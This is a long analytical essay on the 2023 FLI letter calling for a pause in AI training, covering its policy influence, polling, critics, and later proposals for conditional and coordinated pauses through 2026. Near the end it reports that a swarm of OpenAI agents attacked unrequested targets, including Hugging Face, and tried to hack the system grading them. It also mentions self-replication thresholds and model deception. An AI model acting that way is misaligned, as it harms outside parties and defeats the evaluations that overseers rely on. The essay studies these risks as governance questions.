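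In July, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot ranked above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the US lead might have collapsed. By late November opinion had shifted again, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. It pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output.

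FLI's answer about China was good in 2023, but it would be risky to reuse today. If the US leads China by eight or nine months, a six-month American pause would use up most of that lead. If the US leads by four months, the pause would use up all of it. Supporters of a pause today would need China to take part, or would have to argue that the lead is worth giving up.

### What safety work six months allowed

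OpenAI spent six months or more on GPT-4's safety before releasing it, which gives some idea of what a company can do in that time. But this was one company working on one finished model, and outside testers still saw only a weaker version. Anthropic's study of biological risks took about as long, and it measured a single danger without removing it.

During a pause, the companies could probably have tested their existing models more thoroughly, compared results and drafted common rules for testing the next ones. But they probably still would not have known how to show that a much more capable system met FLI's standard of proof. FLI's staff did not expect the governance measures to be ready in six months either, but hoped the pause would help build political will for them.

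The letter also did not say how many people the companies should move to safety work. The LessWrong user who worried about OpenAI's lead expected DeepMind and others to assign a couple of teams each to it and carry on with the rest of their research. Engineers who train large models are not necessarily good at judging whether those models are dangerous, and six months would have left little time to retrain them.

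Delaying Gemini Ultra would have done little for safety by itself. Nothing since its release suggests that it came close to threatening human survival. The value of the pause would therefore have depended almost entirely on how people used the time.

Some of the work went ahead without a pause. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developing safety standards. In September, Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, which linked a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company must have before it continues. Both came within the six months FLI had requested, so that was a realistic period for at least a first draft of some protocols. But neither gave outside auditors the power to stop a training run, and the policy bound only Anthropic.

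We can only guess whether a pause would have produced stronger rules. If the companies could resume only once outside experts had approved their safety protocols, Google would have had a strong reason to finish the protocols, because Gemini Ultra would have been on hold. If the pause simply ended in September, Google could have waited until then, and the pause would hardly have affected OpenAI, which had no GPT-5 to train.

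## Whether the letter helped or hurt the case for AI safety

A pause in 2023 would mostly have delayed one Google model, and no company paused. Supporters now defend the letter on other grounds, arguing that it made concern about advanced AI respectable and pushed governments to act. Some critics within AI safety think FLI made later warnings easier to ignore by calling for an emergency stop when there was no emergency. The evidence for both claims about the letter's influence comes from polls, official documents and what signers said afterwards.

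### The verdicts at six months and a year

Gizmodo's *Everything That's Happened in AI Since Open Letter* (2023) described the so-called pause as "more like a firing gun". It reported that OpenAI had released new models and that Meta and Amazon had moved resources into AI.

Max Tegmark told Semafor in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that the letter's success at this had overwhelmed him. He pointed to the Senate hearings and to people from far outside AI who now objected to "tech bros" deciding the future. Tegmark probably did not invent this goal in hindsight, because Jaan Tallinn had described much the same one in April, when it was too early to know how governments would respond.

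Gary Marcus was less enthusiastic. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, he gave the letter "some credit" for the new attention to AI policy around the world, but thought American policy was still "largely notional, not actual". He found it ironic that GPT-5, essentially the only thing FLI had asked anyone to pause, did seem to be on pause. He gave the letter no credit for that, because he guessed that OpenAI had run early tests and found the results disappointing.

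In his review a year after the letter, FLI's director, Aguirre, listed three government actions: President Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries at the British summit committed to cooperate on AI safety. He welcomed them, but wrote that the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned" and that companies faced almost no liability when people misused their products. FLI had first appealed to the companies, but Aguirre now concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside".

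Aguirre did not say that the letter had caused any of these measures, but FLI had made a stronger claim six months earlier. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It also quotes Stuart Russell, who had once imagined aliens emailing humanity to announce their arrival and getting an out-of-office reply. Russell said that after the letter, governments had come back to the office and read the email. He had signed the letter, so he was not a neutral judge of its effects.

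### What the public thought of a pause

On 3 April 2023, days after the letter became public, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In the question, YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and quoted the leaders' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those asked, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported it, 13% opposed it, and the rest were unsure.

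The question gave only one side of the argument, so YouGov ran a second poll a few days later and randomly gave each person one of three wordings. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also tried a more neutral version that April. It mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed.

| Poll (April 2023) | Sample | What people heard first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
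| YouGov, first poll | 20,810 adults | The leaders' call and their fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | About a third of 1,000 adult citizens | The same | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | About a third | The same, plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, second poll | About a third | Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Some leaders in favour, others against | 51% | 25% |

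YouGov assigned the wordings in its second poll at random, so the poll also serves as a small experiment on the letter. People who were told about the technology leaders and their fears were only four points more likely to support a pause than people who were told nothing. Each group had roughly 330 people and a margin of error of at least five points, so the gap could be chance. Most Americans seem to have liked the idea without famous names to recommend it, though some had presumably heard of the letter already.

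Their support may not have been very firm. The phrase "some kinds of AI development" is unclear about what would stop and what the downsides would be. Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. It also found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the opposite. Only 4% thought AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war. A politician reading these polls could reasonably conclude that a pause would be popular but that few voters would punish anyone for ignoring the idea.

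It is harder to say whether the letter changed anyone's mind, because there is no earlier question about a pause to compare these polls with. The nearest comparison is on regulation. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question in April and found 70%. Differences between the surveys could easily account for the 15-point rise, without any effect from the letter or other events of that spring. The surveys used different samples and answer options, and Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". The share of people expecting more good than harm from AI also rose between the two surveys, from 9% to 48%, which a letter warning of profound risks is unlikely to explain.

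Concern about AI had also been growing for years. GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports that the share of Americans who agreed that AI needs careful management rose from 83% in 2018 to 91% in 2023. The share who "totally" agreed rose from 52% to 71%.

Public support for a slowdown, at least, lasted into the summer. In an August YouGov poll for a new think tank, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

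### Whether the letter moved governments

Governments did a great deal about AI in the year after the letter, but many other events around that time could explain it. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022. Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which is critical of the alarm about AI, dates a turning point in press coverage to February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. GPT-4 followed in mid-March, about two weeks before the letter came out. Hurst (2023), in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, wrote that the letter arrived "amid a flurry of public interest" in tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

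Close observers of the change did not agree on a single cause. In January, the editors of the magazine Asterisk had assumed that their hardest task would be convincing readers to take AI risk seriously. A few months later, Asterisk's *Why Worry?* described a "vibe shift". Its examples included essays in The New Yorker and the Financial Times, public statements by Hinton and Bengio, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling AI an "existential risk", but not the pause letter. Jamie Bernardi, one of 17 AI safety experts interviewed by McLean (2024) for *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought that ChatGPT had caused the rush of interest from policymakers.

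The order of events is not enough to separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's. GPT-4 alarmed people directly, and it also prompted FLI to write the letter, which then alarmed more people. To isolate the letter's effect, one would need to know what governments would have done if GPT-4 had come out and FLI had not published the letter. No country offers that comparison, because every country that had GPT-4 also had news of the letter. The companies sped up after the letter, but they had been speeding up before it too, so it is also hard to show that the letter caused this.

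Officials' responses to the letter are better evidence of its influence than the timing of events. The clearest is the reply from twelve members of the European Parliament, who agreed with FLI's core message and promised rules for foundation models. Senator Hawley also asked witnesses about the moratorium at the May hearing. These responses show that legislators had read or heard about the letter and felt they should answer it. But the Europeans were already writing the AI Act, so FLI probably helped strengthen or speed up a law that was coming anyway.

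Britain offers another possible sign of influence. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the letter, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce had an initial £100 million for research on AI safety, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023). His appointment is weak evidence that the letter had influence, because the government had already set up the taskforce and he had other qualifications, including his knowledge of the industry as an investor. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models as a condition of the role, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). The appointment is better evidence that the letter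 did not discredit the people who signed it. If signing had made them look like cranks, a prime minister would have been unlikely to put a signatory in charge of a national programme three months later.

None of the measures FLI cites would have stopped a company from training a model larger than GPT-4. They are much closer to the audits, oversight and public research listed in the letter's second half than to the pause proposed in its first. The thresholds in the American order and the European law are based on training compute, as FLI had suggested. If the letter influenced policy, it seems to have done so through its least disputed proposals.

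### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction, which listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk to all of society. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, suggested using a single sentence because he wanted a broader consensus than a longer letter could attract.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had stood by the pause letter when Reuters asked him about it, but he kept his own statement short. He told Roose that he had not wanted a long list of possible policies because that "dilutes the message", and told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details". FLI's critics had done so, objecting to the letter's footnotes, its four questions and its standard of proof.

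Hendrycks's group was also more careful about collecting names. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the group first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the laboratories, where some employees signed. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication. They included the heads of the three leading laboratories and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, but not Musk, Wozniak or LeCun. *Statement on AI Risk* (Worley, 2023) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had signed this time. Yudkowsky wanted to shut down the industry and Altman was leading it, so a text that both would sign could include little about what to do.

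The statement's brevity was also the main complaint about it. Fortune's David Meyer thought the lack of detail had helped bring in the companies' leaders, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. Hendrycks said he hoped it would inspire more thought about policy. The brevity did not win over the ethics researchers either. Emily Bender tweeted that people should worry about the harm companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

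Together, the two texts suggest that the laboratories' leaders objected more to FLI's demand than to its fears. The comparison is imperfect because two eventful months separated the texts, and some who signed in May might have refused to sign the same text in March.

Officials also received the statement more warmly than the pause letter. Rishi Sunak shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Reporters asked the White House about extinction again, and Zvi noted with relief in *AI #14* that this time "no one laughed". UKTN quoted the statement rather than the pause letter when explaining why Hogarth's taskforce mattered. Some of the influence people credit to FLI may therefore belong to Hendrycks.

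The FLI letter may have made it easier for Hendrycks to gather support for his own statement. A plain warning can look moderate next to a demand to halt training, and the March letter had shown worried researchers that others shared their concern. But Hendrycks described his statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. If so, the FLI letter had not yet made those leaders feel safe enough to speak publicly, or at least not to sign a call to stop their own work.

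### The false-alarm argument

Critics said from the start that calling for a pause was crying wolf. In March 2023 Zvi reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing, and that calling for one so early would interfere with later warnings. Aschenbrenner later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

In principle, one apparent false alarm could make a later, better-founded warning much less persuasive. As an invented example, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is about to become very dangerous, and expects researchers to sound the alarm 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. An alarm should then raise the estimate to 50%, because real and false alarms are equally likely (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1 are both 0.09). Now suppose an earlier alarm seemed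 to come to nothing, and the listener decides that these researchers sound the alarm half the time even when nothing is wrong. The next alarm should raise a 10% estimate only to about 17%, or 0.09 divided by 0.09 + 0.45.

The letter would hurt the case for AI safety in this way only if people remembered it as a failed prediction. FLI did not predict a disaster by September 2023, and the letter gave no probabilities or dates for the dangers it listed, so a careful reader would not count the quiet months that followed as evidence against it. But many people don't read carefully, and "pause immediately" does sound like a warning of imminent danger.

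In the short run, the evidence is against Aschenbrenner. The next major warning came only two months after the letter, and its signatories included some of the most powerful people in the industry. His own career is also a small counterexample. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length argument that artificial general intelligence would arrive by about 2027. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) disputed his assumptions in detail, which suggests that people were still taking such warnings seriously.

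The letter looks harder to defend in the longer run. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that "doomerism" about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024. He thought some of the loudest voices had provoked a backlash by using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By 2026, he wrote, it had become fashionable to focus on AI's opportunities, although the world was "considerably closer to real danger" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI*, 2026).

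Amodei criticised the general tone of the period and did not name the pause letter. His description fits the letter only in part. The passage about nonhuman minds that might replace us does sound like science fiction, but a six-month halt to a handful of training runs is mild compared with the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed. Amodei had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, and he runs a company that a pause would restrain, which gives him a reason to see calls for one as extreme.

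Zvi answered Amodei in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, but also on the passage of time, because people acted as though not having died yet proved that the danger was overblown. The second explanation is close to Aschenbrenner's. If people treat every uneventful year as evidence against a warning, a warning loses more credibility the earlier it is given. Neither Amodei nor Zvi offered evidence of how much of the backlash came from tone, lobbying or time, let alone from one letter.

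The evidence of how the letter hurt its signatories is more direct. Marcus wrote that he mildly regretted signing because others had "politicized and misinterpreted" the text. Some accused him of trying to hype AI, and others thought he wanted to ban all AI research. He was still glad that the letter had "opened the conversation".

Opinion within the safety community was divided as well. Of the experts McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024, three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake and one was in favour. These four were talking about pauses in general. The subject did not come up with the other 13, and nobody from MIRI was available. Four people thought some voices in the movement pushed views that were too extreme or weird, while Krueger thought the movement was too reluctant to say plainly that AI might take over. Three said the movement had long underestimated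 what it could achieve through the public and through policy. Whatever its faults, the pause letter was a serious attempt to influence both.

### How people remember it

In the same 2026 post, Zvi conceded that people worried about AI had made some errors, including the pause letter, and added that he had "said so at the time".

In a March 2023 post, Zvi wrote, "My overall take is that I am positive about the letter," and said he was happy that it existed. He did not expect the companies to pause, but said he would be "thrilled" if they did. He had serious complaints about the wording and the standard of proof, and said he was still thinking everything through. He also quoted Daniel Eth, who considered the letter a mistake as executed, and disagreed with him.

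Zvi may have turned against the letter later in 2023, or he may have remembered his complaints and forgotten his conclusion. Either would be an easy mistake after three years and many posts, and it matters only because people now use such recollections to judge whether the letter worked. By 2026 the backlash had made early calls for a pause look damaging, so it is natural to remember having had doubts.

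The same caution applies to Tegmark, who said in September 2023, after no pause had happened, that he had never expected one. It also applies to anyone who recalls the letter as the start of the whole debate. What people wrote in March and April 2023 is a better guide to what they believed then. Many of the letter's supporters were hopeful and unsure in those weeks, and would have worded many parts of it differently.

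## How the letter shaped later arguments about pausing AI

In September 2023, as the six months FLI had requested were running out, the Effective Altruism Forum held a written debate about whether to campaign for a pause. The organiser's invitation opened with the letter, which the organiser thought was unlikely to halt AI development but had drawn substantial attention to slowing it down. Most participants thought AI might be catastrophic, and many had signed the letter in March, but nobody would argue for a simple six-month pause. One writer who summarised the debate thought FLI had chosen a compromise so weak that nobody really supported it, and that people had signed to back various stronger positions.

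The participants disagreed about what should replace the six-month pause. Some wanted to wait to pause until just before AI became dangerous. If Western companies reached that point two years ahead of China, for example, they could spend almost two years on safety and still finish first. But they might not know how close the danger was or how far ahead they were. Others wanted to stop until a regulator was ready, or to stop indefinitely, and several wanted no pause at all. FLI had left most of these choices open.

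### Belrose's case against pausing

Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* provoked most of the direct argument. Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse, make a sudden jump in AI's abilities more likely (the overhang argument), and push research underground or into countries with looser rules.

She argued that alignment research depends on trial and error, because engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time and have to test it, notice what goes wrong and correct it. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on models up to GPT-4's level, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. As evidence, she pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. By her account,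 MIRI had since admitted that its work in this period failed, and Stuart Russell's research programme had turned out to be mostly irrelevant to modern systems. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, which was far more useful to study than anything they had in 2019. It is a stronger argument against a pause of many years, during which researchers might learn all they could from GPT-4. One reader also objected that the failure of the older methods did not show that the newer ones worked, since companies that trained their models to behave politely might only have taught them to play a nicer character.

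Belrose also wanted people to judge the pause that governments would realistically impose, not an ideal one. She expected that some countries would stay out and recruit the least cautious researchers, that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and that the question of when to end the pause would become a culture war.

David Manheim, another participant, called this a straw man. He was not asking for an immediate pause, and he agreed that a temporary one in a few countries would be a bad idea. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power, make clear that existing laws applied to AI, and commit to building an international regulator. A halt to the most dangerous projects would follow as part of that system. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) especially agreed that a pause on large training runs was needed, that the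 world could not delay its response, and that the pause should rest on a multilateral agreement.

The complaint is fair about Manheim's own proposal, but FLI had proposed a temporary pause in March, and the introduction to a republished version of Belrose's essay presents the essay as a response to an open letter calling for a pause. However, FLI had wanted every key actor to take part, so it was not asking for a pause in one country either. Belrose replied to Manheim that calling a pause a stopgap does not guarantee that a treaty will follow. She asked whether a stopgap that never led to a treaty would be worse than no pause at all, a question that anybody proposing a first step towards a treaty needs to answer.

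She later said she would oppose a global pause even if governments could arrange one, because enforcing it might lead to permanent worldwide tyranny. She put the chance of that at roughly 30 to 40% if the pause worked, and the existential risk from failed alignment at only 1 to 2%. On those figures, a pause would be much more dangerous than continuing, even if it removed the alignment risk completely. Anyone who accepts her estimate for tyranny and thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction should oppose the pause even if they put the alignment risk at 20%.

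Her conclusion depends much more on the 30 to 40% than on her optimism about alignment. Manheim asked what kind of enforcement she had in mind, since a world body with its own military powers is very different from a treaty with inspections. She gave the treaty some weight but thought a pause would very likely need global government. She offered little evidence for that, and treaties on nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals have not produced a global government. The writer who summarised the debate thought a treaty was much more likely to fail because countries would not sign it or keep to it.

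### Stopping when a model fails a test

Incrementalists, who wanted to reduce risk through testing and reporting rules without first halting development, could support a conditional pause. Altman and Amodei had already proposed versions of this to the Senate, and one alignment researcher argued for it in the forum debate. Regulators would set a danger threshold, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. A company whose model crossed the threshold would have to stop improving the model until the company could show that the danger would not arise.

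The researcher gave several reasons to prefer this to FLI's fixed limit. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to study by the time the pause began. Politicians would have clearer evidence of danger, so they might support a longer pause. More people would agree to the rule, because "don't build it if it would be very dangerous" is hard to oppose and doesn't require anyone to give anything up today. In a survey of 51 experts that year, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

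The researcher accepted that a plain pause is easier to explain, and guessed that campaigners get about five words of the public's attention. A fixed limit also carries less risk of stopping too late. Matthew Barnett and Zvi had much the same disagreement in March over whether people would recognise the danger in time. A conditional pause is partly an attempt to settle that disagreement by having developers look for the danger instead of waiting to notice it, though whether it succeeds depends on the tests.

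### How coordinated pausing would work

At the end of September 2023, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI described how several companies could stop together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, observed that people had called for a temporary moratorium but had not linked it to tests for dangerous capabilities. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people, finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
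2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, including any fine-tuning, and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and holds back related research papers.
3. Other developers learn of the failure from the company, a public announcement or a third party. They stop developing and releasing similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model and protects it from theft. Researchers work out why it failed, and the developer tries to make it safer.
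5. The companies resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In the weakest, companies act voluntarily under public pressure. In another, they sign an agreement, and in a third, they all hire the same auditor, who tells the others when one company's model fails its tests. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

The scheme improves on the letter by giving companies a reason to stop at one time and not another, which FLI's critics had asked for, and by specifying what would let them start again. It also makes honesty easier. A company that stops alone after finding a danger loses ground to its rivals, so it has some reason not to look very hard. If the rivals have to stop as well, it loses less by reporting what it found.

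But Alaga and Schuett did not say how dangerous a model must be to fail an evaluation, or how alike two models must be to count as similar. They wanted the threshold to be very high, because stopping a whole industry is intrusive, but low enough not to miss a dangerous model. Companies would argue over both definitions, with a great deal of money at stake. FLI had the same problem with "more powerful than GPT-4" and "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also warned that an agreement to pause might break antitrust law, and suggested that an independent auditor could reduce the risk. Three years later, subscribers sued several AI companies over an alleged agreement that was much vaguer than the one Alaga and Schuett proposed.

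### "Pauses done right"

Companies could also adopt a conditional pause individually, and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023 was the first attempt. An Anthropic researcher who helped draft it wrote that such policies were "pauses done right". He was glad that people were campaigning for a pause, but thought they had no coherent policy and that nobody liked the six-month proposal. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what should end it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. In his view, anyone with no such condition wants a permanent stop, which he did not think was realistic yet.

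He hoped that companies would make these commitments voluntarily and that governments would then turn them into law. At first, tests would show that models were too weak to be very dangerous. Once a model might be able to take control from people, its developer would have to understand its inner workings well enough to rule out deception, or stop making it more powerful. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this, and wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap to fill in later.

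One reader found the complaint about vagueness infuriating, since "Stop building bigger AIs!" seemed clear enough. A defender of the letter had a better reply, arguing that a company that pauses until it believes its model is safe faces the same commercial pressure that made it hurry. The defender said that outsiders should make that judgment, and that nobody should assume the pause will end, because researchers may not find a way to make the next system safe. This is a good answer to the claim that scaling policies had made the letter unnecessary, since FLI had wanted outside experts to oversee the safety protocols, whereas Anthropic would judge its own compliance.

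Other readers doubted the tests. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model, for example by giving it tools or having it reason step by step, so a model can become dangerous after passing them. The Anthropic researcher conceded he had been too confident about this. He thought companies could deal with it by testing whether a model could correct its own mistakes, and by keeping the most capable models away from the public.

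Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2023), argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the policies lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and gave too optimistic a picture. He thought "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name if a company could not rule out even a 1% risk of extinction, and he also suggested a more neutral one, "Voluntary Safety Commitments". His concern about the name was reasonable, because a politician who hears that companies are already scaling responsibly may see little need for a law.

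Some of the policies' supporters had the same worry. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good policies could dramatically reduce risk but were no substitute for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months promoting the policies, went further in *We're not ready*. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if people built very advanced AI soon and in the current way. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. The pause would cover better algorithms and new AI chips as well as larger models, and he thought the right length might be decades, including short periods of progress.

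Karnofsky still promoted scaling policies because he did not expect to get that pause and was unsure about the partial ones he might get instead. He would probably have welcomed an American law limiting training runs to the current level until scientists could put a convincing bound on the risks, even if other countries had not yet joined. But he thought a pause would do harm if it came from a patchily enforced executive order that the next president would probably cancel. If such a pause collapsed and people decided its supporters had raised a false alarm, the race might resume faster than before. Scaling policies could win over people who thought the danger was small or distant, and would at least establish that some discoveries should stop development.

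He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a reason to be careful with his preference for a policy the companies could accept. But he was unusually open about wanting more than he was promoting. Connor Leahy and a co-author complained that too many people in AI safety, business and politics privately wanted progress towards general AI to stop, but publicly asked only for what seemed feasible. If everybody does that, we can't tell how many people would support the stronger demand.

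### What became of the promises to stop

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to plan its finances so that it could afford to stop training if necessary. Critics pointed out in 2023 that the policy's escape clause would let a company set its commitments aside if it feared that a less careful competitor was about to overtake it.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its scaling policy, which dropped the promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One of the people who developed the idea of scaling policies in 2023 said they were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because a company that was late would have to hold back its own models. That pressure is weaker if a company can revise the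 deadline.

The change bears out what the letter's defender had said about commercial pressure. It also makes FLI's original demand that a pause include "all key actors" look more reasonable than its critics allowed, since the company most willing to promise a pause found that it could not keep the promise alone. Companies still stop some work when alarmed. According to Zvi, Altman said in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI had at least partly halted to deal with severe alignment problems. But OpenAI did this after one of its models had attacked another company, not because a threshold it had set beforehand had been crossed.

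### Three public appeals

FLI tried again in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The table compares both with the letter.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development |
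| Trigger | None; start immediately | None; prohibit it in advance | None stated |
| Duration | At least six months | Until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | None stated |
| Addressee | All AI laboratories, then governments | Nobody named | The US government, supporting an international effort |
| Signers | More than 30,000 people, few of them from the leading laboratories | Scientists including Bengio and Hinton, right-wing media figures and others | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies |

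In 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which addressed the objection that had caused it the most trouble, that six months was either pointless or a disguised request for a much longer pause. The prohibition has no fixed term, and it is clear what would end it. FLI also moved the limit from the next model to a system that nobody had built, so people could sign without asking any company to cancel a product. But this made the limit vaguer. Officials could have turned "more powerful than GPT-4" into a number, but there is no agreed measure of superintelligence, so a company could keep training larger models and say each time that the new one did not count.

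The employees asked for even less. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of development outrunning people's ability to understand or control it. They said society might need to "buy time", but no company or country could safely slow down alone, and the world had no means of slowing everyone down together. They asked the American government to help create those means, but did not say when anyone should use them.

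### Preparing to slow down and slowing down

Anthropic had taken a similar position in June 2026, when it published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It wanted society to have the option of a slowdown or pause, and said its policy institute would study what a credible one would require. When the employees' statement came out a month later, the company said this research pointed to the need for "tools to deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI endorsed the statement too, writing that "at some point in the future" AI might advance so fast that the world would need to slow it. OpenAI had also written "at some point" in the passage FLI quoted in 2023, and it still did not say how anyone would recognise that point.

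In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi called the employees' letter the most important open letter in years. He thought the employees had succeeded by separating whether to slow AI down today from whether governments should be able to do it. People can disagree about the first and still agree on the second, since diplomacy, monitoring and new technical methods all take time. He argued that if nobody prepares, a slowdown will be impossible by the time it is necessary, or governments will have to use much cruder methods.

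In 2023 Zvi had supported a pause largely as practice for a later one, but by 2026 his emphasis had changed. That year he wrote that until he learned of OpenAI's attack on another company, he would have opposed forcing the laboratories to slow down for its own sake, because it was premature and the available tools were poor. He wanted the laboratories to move people to safety work and prepare for coordination. He also favoured a conditional pause, with the law making any laboratory that failed its safety tests stop until it could pass.

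The separation also made the statement much easier to sign. FLI's list of prominent signatories in 2023 had nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Zvi quotes a count from the evening of 28 July 2026 of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind. These signers were about 4% of the three companies' combined staff, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's, but they included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Zvi noted that SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was conspicuously missing.

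Nate Soares, who had signed the 2023 letter although he thought it asked too little, went through the new statement clause by clause. He welcomed its warning about automated research and its clear request for help. But he thought "that outcome is not guaranteed" was a feeble description of a technology that some experts gave a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He compared the wording to engineers advertising a bridge's shorter commutes while arguing about whether it will collapse. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because an ordinary reader would think of today's security problems while some of the signers meant human extinction. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

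Zvi preferred that sentence too, but expected many people to refuse to sign a statement containing the word "stop". He thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it. FLI had also gained signatures by being vague, but this left it unclear what the signers had agreed to. The employees have less of this problem because their request is modest enough for most of them to mean it, though the problem could return as soon as somebody asks them to use the tools.

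Another reader doubted the statement would work, because the American government was reluctant to give international bodies any control over a technology with military uses. The reader compared the signers to the physicists who had opposed nuclear weapons and found that building the bomb gave them little say over it.

### Amodei's change of mind

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who had signed the employees' statement, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models now. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried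 to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others could check its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

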